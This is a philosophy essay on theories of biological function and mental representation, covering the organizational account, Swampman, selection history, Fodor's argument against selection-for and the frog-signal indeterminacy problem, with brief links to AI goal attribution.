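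The heart's noise is also a problem for the propensity theory. Because doctors now listen to hearts, removing the noise while holding pumping fixed would slightly lower the probability of survival. The theory therefore seems to make alerting doctors a function of the noise. Bigelow and Pargetter concede that this sounds wrong. They suggest that we are reluctant to call it a function because the noise is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone. They also suggest that the theory might need a clause to exclude such cases, but they do not supply one.

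A heart that cannot pump gives its owner no greater propensity to survive, so on this definition it has no function and cannot malfunction. Bigelow and Pargetter discuss a related case, in which a person's lungs have failed and a heart that pumps well may no longer improve the person's chances. They say the heart is still performing its function because its natural habitat is the rest of a healthy body, where pumping would help. This explains cases where the fault is in the heart's surroundings, but not cases where the heart itself is defective.

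### Parts that maintain what maintains them

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed the organizational account in 2009. On their account, a trait has a function in a system if the trait helps maintain the system's organization, the organization produces and maintains the trait, and the system has different parts that contribute in different ways. The heart meets these conditions. It sends blood to the cells that build and repair the body, including the heart itself. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does not produce distinct parts with different jobs, so nothing in it has a function.

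Whether such a loop exists does not depend on anyone's interests. Pumping belongs to the loop, and the noise does not, unless we draw the system's boundary widely enough to include the doctor. The account also explains, without mentioning ancestors, why pumping matters. If the pumping stops, the body will break down, and the heart with it.

It is less clear that the account can explain why a stopped heart is *supposed* to pump. The heart no longer helps to maintain anything, so it fails the first condition. The body's organisation still needs something to pump blood, but an artificial pump would meet that need just as well, so the need alone does not make pumping this heart's job. We assign the job to the heart because other hearts pump, or because this one used to, and either reason goes beyond the body's present organisation.

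Parasites raise a different problem for the organizational account. *Toxoplasma gondii* alters the behaviour of the mice it infects. If the altered behaviour exists because it spreads the parasite, then spreading the parasite seems to be its function. But the behaviour does not help maintain the mouse, or even the mouse and parasite together, so the organizational account needs some amendment to give it a function. A selected-effect theory easily gives the behaviour a function.

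### Work and selection

García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that selected-effect theories look for function in the wrong place, because natural selection does no physical work. On their view, selection is a passive filter on traits, and the work is done by organisms, which spend energy on staying alive, building hearts, and producing more offspring than will survive. Without that surplus, there would be nothing to select among. They conclude that selection presupposes function and does not explain how it arises.

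They add that the theory leads to a vicious regress. The heart's function depends on the success of earlier hearts, but those hearts succeeded because they did something useful. If that useful effect was a function because still earlier hearts succeeded, we never reach the source of the function.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon sketch an alternative in which function depends on what the organism is doing now. Organisms tend to break down as entropy (roughly, disorder) increases, and they persist only by working against this. A function is work in that direction, and it has an amount as well as a direction. They compare it to velocity at an instant. A projectile covers no distance in an instant, but it still has a velocity, which can be found with calculus from the distances it covers in shorter and shorter times. Similarly, one could measure the metabolic work a mammal does from moment to moment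 to replace the heat it loses through its skin.

I think the selected-effect theorist has a good answer to the regress. For pumping to be selected for, earlier hearts had to pump and so help their owners, but their pumping did not already have to be a function. The regress ends with the first hearts, whose pumping was only a useful effect. Pumping became a function when hearts spread or persisted because of it.

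The complaint that selection does no work also doesn't seem to count against selected-effect theories. Their proponents can agree that hearts do the work, since the effect they cite is the work of earlier hearts. They mention selection to explain why there are hearts today, which the work of today's hearts cannot explain.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon can still say that a function fixed by the past makes no difference to what a heart does now. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, grants that selected functions lack this causal power, but argues that they still have a role in physiologists' explanations of how bodies operate. A textbook account of circulation, for example, describes hearts that work properly, and a theory of function identifies which hearts those are. García-Valdecasas and Deacon's alternative is weaker here, because a heart that has stopped does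 no work. They note that their view has much in common with Cummins's and may face the same objections.

### Kumar's objection

In a dialogue by Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth, Kumar raises a simpler objection to appeals to evolution. He accepts that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but of the heart's function he says, "I want to know what in itself makes it have that function". He thinks a heart formed by chance in a swamp would have the same function, and he calls evolution a red herring.

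A selected-effect theorist could reply with Garson's comparison to being a sibling, which nobody would look for in a person's anatomy. The comparison shows that not every property has to meet Kumar's demand, but it does not show that he is wrong to apply it to functions. He has a practical reason to do so, since he thinks that what it is to have a function or a goal matters more for AI alignment than where the function or goal came from.

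In a comment on the dialogue, a reader doubts that there is a physical answer. People can build a logic gate from many different components, and many different programs can implement the same algorithm, so we may learn little about what a thing is for from its physical makeup. Wentworth's proposal avoids this problem because it concerns patterns rather than materials.

### The shortest description

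Petersen asks Wentworth to imagine someone who spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a nearly solid sphere. Wentworth says that the scattered pieces did not have the purpose of fitting together, but that the pile does. He would say the same of an identical pile that the sea had washed up by chance. Such a pile is far more likely to come from someone trying to make the pieces fit than from chance, and it looks optimised whatever its origin.

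He makes this precise by considering the shortest computer program that generates some data. If that program has the form "find the x that makes this objective as large as possible, subject to these constraints", and every program without such a step is much longer, the data is "well-modeled as having been optimized" for that objective.

For example, a delivery driver can visit 50 towns in 50! different orders, so specifying the order she chose takes about 214 bits. Suppose she chose the shortest route and we have a map. A program that finds the shortest route through these towns might take 100 bits, which saves 114. On Wentworth's proposal, this saving means the route is for keeping the distance down. If she had picked the order at random, no such program would shorten the description.

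Wentworth's example is a neural network trained to play Go. Petersen suggests that, instead of listing all the weights, one could send a message giving the number of layers, the number of nodes in each and the loss used in training. Wentworth replies that the weights would still look quite random to someone who had the message, but that what remained would be truly random and impossible to compress, provided that training had started from random values. The message in effect briefly describes how the weights arose, so the proposal leaves history out only in the sense that this description does not have to be true.

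Optimisation is rarely complete, so Wentworth suggests allowing for things that are merely among the best options. Weak optimisation is then hard to detect. If the driver's route is only in the best thousandth of all routes, knowing this saves about 10 bits, far fewer than the 100 needed to state the objective. But we have to state the objective only once, so over many days the total savings would exceed 100 bits.

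Petersen worries that the test is too easy to pass, since the laws of physics and the right starting conditions would also compress a description of a rock. Wentworth notes that physicists can express those laws as optimisation, through the principle of least action. He therefore asks how much a further objective would compress what we do not already know. This helps with the rock, but it makes the answer depend on what we know. Someone without the map would have to include the towns' positions in the program. At 20 bits a town, that adds 1,000 bits, which makes the program far longer than a plain list of the order. The route therefore counts as optimised for distance only relative to knowledge that includes the map.

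The answer also depends on the programming language. A standard theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. For a network with billions of weights, this amount may be negligible when we ask whether the network is optimised at all. But it may be large enough to determine which of two similar objectives we attribute to the network, which is often what we most want to know.

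Petersen thinks the result is less objective than a "God's-eye-view deep fact" but more objective than somebody's opinion about what a thing is for. That seems right. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but a train's speed relative to the track does not depend on what anyone thinks. Similarly, once we fix a language and a body of knowledge, which description is shortest is a fact, whether or not anybody has found it. Kumar welcomes the remaining relativity because he wants to leave room for real ambiguity about hammers and doorstops. It is less welcome to someone who wants to know what goals an AI system has, unless there is a reason to prefer one language and body of knowledge to another.

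The participants are less sure that they have found a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Petersen distinguishes saying that a heart is well modelled as the result of optimisation for pumping from saying that it is supposed to pump. Kumar suggests that things that work for something we care about are supposed to go on working. That standard would depend on what we care about, as Searle says all functions do. Wentworth warns against reading too much into the word "should". The spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 presumably has the function of getting into cells, though nobody thinks it morally ought to. Petersen agrees that the standard need not be moral, but he still wants to be able to say that something "was optimized for this but it's not always or very good at it".

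The shortest-description test can allow for some failure of this kind. If the driver swaps two neighbouring towns by mistake, we can describe her route as the shortest one with an exception, which adds about 6 bits to the description. After 19 such mistakes, the exceptions have cancelled the 114-bit saving, and the route no longer counts as even a bad attempt at a short trip. A heart that has stopped might still count as malfunctioning while it is in a body, if "organised for circulation, except that the heart has stopped" is the shortest description of the whole. If a surgeon removed the heart, and disease had damaged it so badly that nothing in its structure pointed to pumping, it would have no function under this test, though its function would still be to pump blood under a selected-effect theory.

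## Swampman and the objection from creatures without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a body in perfect order with no history at all. This is the opposite of a diseased heart, which can have a long history of selection but no ability to pump. In his example, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Nobody can tell the replica, Swampman, from Davidson. It leaves the swamp, seems to recognise his friends, appears to return their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

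Philosophers usually cite Swampman against theories that make thought depend on history, but Davidson thought that history mattered. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) quotes him as saying that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He could not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it made, or have any thoughts. In his view, it lacked a personal past, since it had never met Davidson's friends or learned a word from anyone. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in her 1984 book and also denied that it would have beliefs or hopes, but her reason was that it had no evolutionary past.

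Critics who reject both verdicts argue as follows:

1. Swampman has thoughts, and organs with functions.
2. Swampman has no history of selection, either by evolution or by learning.
3. Therefore, neither thoughts nor functions require a history of selection.

### Organs, thoughts and goals

Philosophers agree that Swampman's heart pumps but disagree about whether pumping is its function. Boorse raised this question in 1976, before Davidson introduced Swampman, by imagining a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident. Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, reports Boorse's view that we could still ascribe functions to the rabbits' parts. If one of the rabbits had a leaking heart valve, most people would call the valve defective. On a selected-effect theory it would not be defective, because there is nothing the valve is supposed to do.

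The version about thoughts is an objection to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a mental state represents by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. For example, a signal from a frog's eye makes the frog shoot out its tongue in a certain direction. The tongue's function is to catch insects, which it can do only if an insect is there, so the signal represents an insect there. If functions require a history of selection, the same signal in a frog formed by accident represents nothing, even though it makes the tongue shoot out in the same way.

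One can also ask whether Swampman has goals. Suppose he finds himself standing in water and walks to the dry bank, going round a log on the way. He looks as if he is trying to get dry, but on the historical proposal, reaching the bank is a success only if similar outcomes reinforced his disposition to walk there, and none did. Butlin accepts that Swampman is not at first an agent. A critic could agree that Swampman's organs have no functions and still reject Butlin's view, because Boorse's account of goals requires only that a system adjust its behaviour to bring about the same result, and Swampman does.

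### Denying that Swampman has functions or thoughts

Millikan denies that Swampman's organs have functions. She says that they work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, and that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Searle in effect holds the same view about everyone's organs.

Fred Dretske defended the same conclusion with the example of a car that comes together by chance. He held that the part that looks just like a fuel gauge has no function. If its needle stayed at "full" while the tank emptied, the part would not be broken, because nobody had put it there to measure fuel. This seems right about the car, but it may not apply to hearts. A gauge gets its function from its designers, so a gauge that nobody designed has none. Boorse's rabbits are a problem because hearts never had designers and still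 seem to have functions.

Neander first replies that biologists assign organisms to species by descent, so Swampman is not human, and a cow-like creature formed by accident is not a cow. In a passage that Sebastián quotes, she argues that we should find the theory that works best for real creatures and then apply it to Swampman, rather than let our intuitions about him decide whether he has thoughts.

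Millikan agrees about species but asks why anyone should defer to biologists' usage, since the dispute might be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of campers who circled a tree to see a squirrel, which always stayed on the far side of the trunk with its belly towards them, and who argued about whether they had gone round it. The answer depends only on what "going round" means, and whether Swampman thinks may likewise depend only on what "thinking" means.

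Millikan argues that human psychology does not cover the states in Swampman's head, and her argument rests on what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind resemble one another for a good reason, so we can learn about most of them by examining a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs copy their genes from the same pool and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. You and Davidson belong to a real kind of this sort. Davidson and Swampman belong to another, because they have the same inner structure. But it does not follow that you and Swampman belong to the same real kind. We could predict that Swampman's mouth will water at the smell of food, but only because he duplicates one particular human whose mouth did.

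This argument shows at most that Swampman's thoughts would not be human thoughts. Millikan adds that no wider kind could include him without including everything else. We could get from a swamp person to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower by changing one molecule at a time, and she sees no natural place to stop. But two things can really differ even if one changes gradually into the other, as day does into night.

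She has a better argument about what Swampman's thoughts could be about. Suppose a critic says that Swampman is thinking of Davidson's wife because he is disposed to react to her in certain ways. He would react the same way to a woman in Australia who looked just like her, if that woman moved to his town, and he would fail to react to Davidson's wife if she wore a good enough disguise. To exclude these cases, the critic must say that they are not normal conditions for recognising her. Davidson's past with his wife can help determine which conditions are normal for him, but Swampman has no such past.

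The argument is convincing for thoughts about particular people, but less so for the thought that the water is wet, which does not seem to require earlier acquaintance with this water.

### Whether an imagined creature can refute the theory

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), lets critics say that Swampman has thoughts but denies that this refutes teleosemantics. He regards the theory as a scientific reduction, like the discovery that water is H₂O. People ordinarily identify water as the stuff that has no colour, smell or taste and is safe to drink, and chemists discovered that this stuff is H₂O. We can imagine a place where a different liquid, XYZ, fits the same description, but this does not refute the chemists' discovery. Similarly, people ordinarily identify beliefs and desires by what they do. Papineau takes teleosemantics to claim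 that, in the actual world, the states that do these things are states with a history of selection. That claim could be true even if states without such a history could do the same things in an imaginary case like Swampman's.

Actual cases are different from imagined ones. A chemist can treat a little heavy water, which contains a different form of hydrogen, as an exception to keep the theory simple. But Papineau says teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of real swamp-people.

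Papineau had previously told critics to give up the intuition that Swampman thinks. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would then be all right to kill swamp-people for meat. Papineau first thought that swamp-people might be conscious without having beliefs, and that this would make killing them wrong. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people accept the painless killing of conscious animals that cannot make plans or form relationships, and that a creature without beliefs or desires could not do either.

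David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar difficulty. In their example, a patient needs a brain implant to restore lost beliefs, and surgeons accidentally use one that formed by chance in the laboratory overnight. If the implant works perfectly, the patient's complaining that it has no history of selection would be absurd. Papineau answers both cases by saying that we care about what beliefs and desires do, not about the kind of state that happens to do it in our world.

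This defence works, but it limits teleosemantics to the claim that everything that does think has a history, and gives up the claim that nothing could think without one. Papineau leaves open whether Swampman would have beliefs, because he thinks the answer depends on how we apply the word "belief" to imaginary cases. This more modest theory therefore can't settle whether a new kind of thing could have thoughts or goals without a suitable past.

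### Real organisms and random genes

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, restates the objection without an imaginary creature. There was a time when no organism represented anything. Then a mutation gave one creature, which Peters calls C1, a new inner state. The state became active when something, say a predator, was nearby, and it made C1 respond in a way that helped it survive. C1's offspring inherited the state and behaved the same way. According to teleosemantics, the state could represent predators in the offspring, because by then it had a short history of selection, but it represented nothing in C1.

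C1 was real, and there must also have been a first creature with each later type of representation. Peters therefore thinks that Papineau cannot dismiss these cases as a few exceptions. He adds in a note that the same argument applies to biological functions in general. He also thinks it doesn't help to say that evolution is gradual, since some creature must have had the first representation even if it differed only very slightly from what came before. A defender might reply that if representation comes in degrees, there may have been no first case.

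Peters's example is more realistic than Davidson's but less troubling. It is much easier to believe that a simple animal with a new reflex has no thoughts than that someone who discusses his career with you has none. Selected-effect theorists already accept that the first heart to pump better did not yet have the function of pumping better, and they can say the same about C1's new state. There is also only one C1 for each type of representation, compared with all the descendants that inherited it.

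The problem is worse for philosophers who, like Dretske, combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience is a form of representation. They would have to say that the first creature with the relevant state was unconscious while its offspring were conscious, although all of them behaved the same way. Peters argues that consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour. This is a serious objection to combining the two views, but someone who holds only a selected-effect theory of function does not have to explain consciousness.

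Sebastián makes the case more realistic by using genetics. A computer produces random 0s and 1s and reads each pair as one of the four bases of DNA. A machine builds DNA with this sequence, and technicians put it into a cell that can develop into a whole organism. Nearly every attempt fails, but one might produce a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. A clone made from a map of Davidson's DNA would share Davidson's evolutionary history, whereas Randoman's DNA is not a copy of anybody's.

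A human genome has about three billion bases, so the chance of producing any particular one at random is 1 in 4^3,000,000,000, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Many other genomes would also produce a human-like baby, but the odds would still be negligible. Sebastián replies that the process only has to be possible under the laws of nature, however unlikely it is. He also thinks Randoman is a better test of our intuitions than Swampman, because Randoman grows up, goes to school and could get a PhD.

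However, Papineau's defence already covers Randoman, because Papineau claimed only that no creatures without the right history exist, not that they are physically impossible.

Sebastián has a stronger argument, which does not depend on genetics. Randoman goes into a shop because he wants strawberries and thinks he sees some. They turn out to be raspberries, so he buys peaches. If we can fully explain this without saying that his mental states represent anything, we could explain our own shopping the same way, and we would not need representations to explain what people do. If we cannot, then Randoman has representations, and having them does not require a history of selection.

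A defender might say that Randoman has only a substitute, "representation*", which resembles representation but lacks its history. Sebastián answers that we have representation* too, because we share all of Randoman's relevant present properties. So if representation* is enough to explain his behaviour, it also explains ours. This reply is hard to answer if we want a theory of representation only to explain behaviour.

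### What makes representations a kind

In 2020 Peter Schulte made a related criticism of the comparison with water, which Papineau sets out and tries to answer in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022). Water covers 71% of the earth, but that is not what makes it water. Being H₂O is a better candidate because it explains how water behaves. Schulte argues that a belief's present physical makeup, not its history of selection, explains how the belief behaves, and that Swampman has the same makeup.

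Papineau replies that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. What makes something a member of a kind should explain why certain features go together across the whole kind, but it need not explain why each member has them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop. They share this combination because selection favoured it in each lineage that hunted insects in the air, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

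Papineau thinks that representational systems form a kind for the same reason. Sophisticated eyes, for example, evolved independently dozens of times. Animals with representational systems can typically recognise the same thing from different angles, work out its shape from intermediate representations of edges and distances, and adjust their responses by learning. These features occur together because selection repeatedly favoured animals that could fit their behaviour to their circumstances. Papineau holds that representation consists in having been selected for this, and he now concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

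This gives history a role that one creature's present structure could not fill. But a critic can accept the whole explanation and still say that selection is only the cause of representational systems. Car factories explain why so many cars are alike, but a car built in a shed is still a car. Applied to his own example, Papineau's account also has the odd consequence that a bat formed by accident would not be an aerial insectivore, however many moths it caught. And if Swampman has no beliefs, the question about eating him returns, unless Papineau still holds that our moral concern depends on what a creature's states do and not on whether they are beliefs.

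### Two laboratories

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that we cannot use Swampman as an example of a creature with representations, because whether he has them is the point in dispute. But Richmond thinks Swampman can still be useful, just as cardboard cutouts of worms and flies are useful to researchers who show them to frogs and toads to study how they catch prey. The cutouts lack most features of real prey, so if an animal responds to them as usual, its response does not depend on the missing features.

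Richmond uses Swampman to test whether scientific explanations depend on history. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams test their subject's memory and navigation, record his brain activity and build models that describe him as representing his surroundings. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman should be worse at predicting his behaviour, explaining how his brain produces it, or guiding medical treatment. He concludes that these explanations do not rely on a history of selection. If the role of representation in such explanations determines what representation is, we should not define it by history.

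Experiments that remove something can mislead, since an animal may perform normally after losing part of its brain only because another part has taken over. Richmond therefore considers whether anything could be compensating for Swampman's missing history, and finds no plausible candidate. One candidate is the scientists' assumption that their subject is an ordinary human, which leads them to judge his memory by human standards. But their predictions and treatments work even if this assumption is false. Richmond cites Louise Antony's similar point that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas.

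Richmond and Papineau disagree about what defines a scientific kind. Richmond asks what scientists need in order to explain how a given creature does things, while Papineau asks why so many creatures are alike. Richmond's test is less of a threat to the selected-effect theory of organs. When biologists say what hearts are for, they are often explaining why animals have hearts. If the team studying Swampman said that he has a heart because earlier hearts pumped blood, they would be wrong, since the lightning produced his heart. Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations that use representations, and accepts that history matters when we ask how a brain came to be organised as it is.

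### Acquiring functions after the lightning

Swampman has no history when he appears, but he soon acquires one. A theorist who thinks learning can create functions may therefore say that Swampman starts without functions and gains them as he learns. How soon he gains them depends on the theory.

On Neander's definition of function for physiology, Swampman's heart never acquires a function, because he has no ancestors. On Millikan's definition, his child's heart could have one, because it would be a copy of his and would exist partly because his heart pumped. Garson's theory requires things that compete with one another, so Swampman's synapses could acquire functions once some had driven out others, but his heart could not, because it has no competitors. Shea also counts an outcome's contribution to an individual's own survival. Swampman would die within minutes if his heart stopped, so on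 Shea's view it might have a function after several minutes, because its earlier pumping helps to explain why he still has a heart that pumps.

If Swampman's thoughts can acquire content only through feedback, they would acquire it unevenly. Suppose he reaches for a cup, gets it, and becomes more likely to reach that way again. The states that guided his hand now have the beginnings of a history. But Millikan points out that someone may have a thought about molybdenum and never put it to use. Swampman might therefore soon be able to think about cups but never about molybdenum, although both thoughts came into his head in the same flash. Millikan would not accept that learning is enough, because she holds that evolutionary history determines how a person's learning fixes what their thoughts are about.

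Michael Tye, in a 1998 passage that Peters quotes, suggests another way for Swampman to acquire thoughts: his inner states come to represent the things they track once he has functioned well in his environment for long enough. Peters objects that this makes thoughts depend on the wrong things. Suppose a creature has an inner state that makes it run away from a harmless slithery animal. Running away wastes energy, so on Tye's view the state presumably does not represent the animal. If the animals then caught a disease deadly to the creature, running away would become useful, and the state would start to represent them even though nothing in the creature had changed.

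In reply to the appeal to learning, Richmond argues that scientists could study Swampman before he had learned much, and that their explanations would apparently work just as well. If a few minutes of learning are enough to give him representations, it is also unclear why a theory of representation should mention evolution.

A defender can cite Garson's comparison with being a sibling, since a child can become one without changing at all. But becoming a sibling doesn't give the child any new abilities, and it seems that gaining thoughts and goals should. On the middle position, Swampman's first walk to the bank had no goal. If getting dry made him more likely to leave the water next time, his second walk might have one, even if he took the same steps.

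### Historically and structurally optimized things

Abram Demski's 2025 essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes historical from structural optimization. Roughly, a thing is historically optimized if a process such as selection or design produced it, and structurally optimized if it has the sort of structure such a process would produce, whatever its origin. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense, which Wentworth's shortest-description proposal is meant to measure.

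Demski considers a cloud of gas that happens to spell out "1+1=2". If meaning requires historical optimization, the pattern is not about arithmetic, which is what most people would expect. But if Swampman wrote the same sum on a blackboard on his first day and explained it to a class, neither the sum nor his explanation would be about arithmetic either. On this view, we would also have to know where a thing came from before we could say what it meant or what it was for, and a chance duplicate of a trained neural network would have none of the functions that training gave the original.

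If structural optimization is enough, Swampman can mean what he writes, but it is harder to deny that the gas means something too, since its marks look optimized whatever their origin, like Wentworth's washed-up driftwood. A defender could answer that Swampman would correct a student who wrote "3", whereas nothing uses the gas to add or corrects the "2" when it drifts out of shape. This distinction is sensible, but it makes meaning depend on how the marks are used, and not only on whether they look optimized.

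Mistakes are another problem for the structural view. Suppose the gas had spelled out "1+1=3". It could be a failed attempt at "1+1=2", with the last digit wrong, or at "1+2=3", with the second digit wrong. If a person had written it, we could ask which sum she meant, but the structure of the gas fits both answers equally well.

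## Whether selection history settles one function or many

No fact about the cloud of gas determines which sum its marks got wrong, because nobody meant either sum. Selected-effect theorists expect a history of selection to settle what a trait is for, even though nobody intended the trait to do anything. Philosophers usually test this on the frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild most such things are flies, and flies are food. If we assume for simplicity that all of them are flies, then every snap that fed an ancestral frog caught a fly, food, and a small dark moving thing. Those past successes therefore fit "catch flies", "catch food" and "catch small dark moving things" equally well.

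The three descriptions come apart once the frog meets something new. Suppose an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past a frog, and the frog swallows it. If the snap is for catching small dark moving things, it succeeded. If it is for catching flies or food, it failed. A scrap of meat on a moving thread is food but not a fly, so it divides the descriptions differently. If the history fits all three, and someone has to choose one before we can say whether the frog made a mistake, then the frog's function depends on an observer after all. (The same question arises for an AI agent that learned the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end.)

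### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could never separate properties that always occurred together. His *Against Darwinism* starts from the distinction between selection of and selection for. If a process favours frogs that catch flies, and the flies are the only black dots around, it also favours frogs that catch black dots. The claim that there was selection for catching flies, and not for catching dots, is about circumstances that never arose. It implies that if most of the dots had been pellets, frogs that snapped at them would not have prospered.

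Fodor asks what could make such a claim true. A plant breeder's intentions can make it true, but natural selection has no intentions. In his example, Granny grows zinnias for market, and the zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, because price is what she cares about, and she would keep the short-rooted plants if those sold better.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the full argument he finds in a later book by Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Suppose traits T and T* always occur together in a population.

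1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would happen if T and T* came apart must be true.
2. Those claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.
5. Therefore, there is never selection for T but not for T*.

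Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini defend step 4 by pointing out that whether a trait helps an organism depends heavily on the organism's circumstances. Fodor later denied that their book reached the conclusion in step 5, and said its thesis was only that there can be no theory of selection for traits. Sober quotes several passages from the book that seem to reach that conclusion.

Sober answers step 4 with a model that R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In a population that mates at random, and in which sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for producing daughters if males outnumber females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring, the males average two each and the females three, and parents of daughters can expect more grandchildren. From the model we can work out what would happen in populations that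 have never existed, and it does not require selection to have a mind. Sober thinks it is a mathematical truth. If mathematical truths can be laws, step 4 is false; if they can't, step 2 is false, because the model supports the relevant claims without being a law.

His more basic reply is that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal relation between having the trait and reproducing more successfully. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that we can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by leaving out one and then the other. Biologists can test traits the same way. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each in turn in a laboratory and see which one the animals need. Although the experimenters have minds, they discover a fact about selection, which is a mindless process.

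In an earlier exchange, Fodor came close to conceding this. He retold Sober's example of a sorting toy with round red marbles and square ones of other colours, and agreed that the toy sorts for shape rather than colour because its holes are round. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asks why mechanisms in nature could not ground the same distinction, and Fodor's argument gives no good reason.

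### When both properties matter

Sober's reply shows that selection can separate properties that always occurred together, but only if one of them made no difference, as the heart's noise made none. The frog is a harder case because its prey's nutritional value and appearance both mattered. Frogs would have starved if the small dark things in their habitat had been pellets, and they would also have starved if the flies had been large and pale, because frogs would not have snapped at them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither property was a mere side effect of the other.

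The property of being a fly does worse on this test, because frogs would have done equally well if other insects of the same size, colour and nutritional value had replaced the flies. The test therefore seems to support a combined description, such as Nicholas Agar's 1993 proposal that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving food. On this view, the signal would be a mistake if the pellet or a large pale grub caused it, but not if the meat did.

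If we combine everything that mattered, the list keeps growing. For example, the flies also had to be free of poison. Artiga objects in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no scientist attributes such contents to animals. This objection is a reason to doubt Agar's account of what the frog's signal means. It is weaker against a long list of functions, because a selected-effect theorist need not expect a function to fit into a short phrase.

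Fodor also raised cases in which no experiment could separate two properties. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so no creature could have met one property without the other. The reply in the encyclopedia is that if the two properties differ in what they can cause, selection can be for one and not the other. If they do not differ, then on one plausible view they are a single property with two names, and both names pick out the same function. This works for functions, but it does not explain how people can think of a figure's sides without thinking of its angles.

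### One effect after another

A different indeterminacy would remain even if no two properties always occurred together. The frog's snap catches a fly, which feeds the frog, which helps it survive, which lets it reproduce. In 1995 Karen Neander described a chain like this that begins with a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground and reach richer summer pasture. It becomes better nourished, resists disease and escapes predators more often, and so leaves more offspring. Each effect helped bring about the next, and all of them contributed to the selection of the gene.

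If a whole series of effects explains why a trait was selected, the whole series is its function. Asking which effect made the difference does not single one out, because they all did. A frog's snap can be for catching prey and also for feeding the frog, just as someone can flip a switch in order to turn on a light and in order to read.

Malfunction makes this answer harder to accept. Suppose a frog catches a fly but cannot digest it because its gut is diseased. The snap has not fed the frog, yet nothing is wrong with its tongue. It seems sensible to blame the part whose own contribution failed, which requires us to say where the tongue's contribution ends and the gut's begins. That division has a factual basis, because surgeons could replace the gut and leave the tongue alone. Remote effects such as survival cannot distinguish these parts, since the tongue, the gut and the kidneys all contribute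 to survival. Carolyn Price has proposed principles that would pick out one correct function for each trait, though Berent Enç raised problems for them.

The causes of the frog's signal form a chain too. Light bounces off the fly and makes a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes the signal. We can therefore ask whether the signal is for detecting the fly or the pattern on the retina. Artiga calls this "horizontal" indeterminacy, and uses "vertical" for the question of which of the fly's own properties the signal represents.

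### What uses the signal and what sets it off

Many of the replies concern what the frog's signal represents, and they add something to the bare notion of function. Ruth Millikan looks at the signal's consumer, the system that uses it, which in the frog is the system that catches prey. That system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. So on her theory the signal means that there is frog food there, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Millikan also has a reason to deny that the signal represents the pattern on the retina, since that pattern does not feed frogs.

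Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria shows the attraction of this approach. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down to mud with little oxygen. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets are still lining up with the local field, so there is no mistake under a theory that considers only the field. For Millikan there is a mistake, because the system that moves the bacteria needs to reach water with less oxygen, whichever way north is.

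However, a consumer usually needs many things. A frog gains little from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby. Millikan can leave out gravity because it does not vary with the frog's signals, but infections and crows do vary. She argues that a signal must also carry information about what it represents. Male hoverflies, for instance, dart after passing shapes that may be females. Their success depends on the female being fertile, but Millikan says the male's visual system receives no information about fertility.

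Martínez doubts this in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. Suppose that 10 of every 100 passing objects are female hoverflies and that 8 of the 10 are fertile. The male's detector fires at all 10 females and at 9 of the other 90 objects. Its firing raises the chance that an object is a fertile female from 8% to 8 in 19, or about 42%. The signal therefore carries information about fertile females in one ordinary sense, although the detector cannot tell a fertile female from an infertile one. The same reasoning applies to fertile females that will not be eaten before they breed.

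Neander looks instead at what sets off the signal. A visual system can have the function of responding to something, meaning that the thing causes the system to change in a certain way. The frog's visual system was never sensitive to how nutritious things were, so there cannot have been selection for that sensitivity. On her theory, the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", which excludes both infections and crows. She excludes the pattern on the retina by pointing out that frogs respond to it as a means of responding to the thing in front of them, not the other way round.

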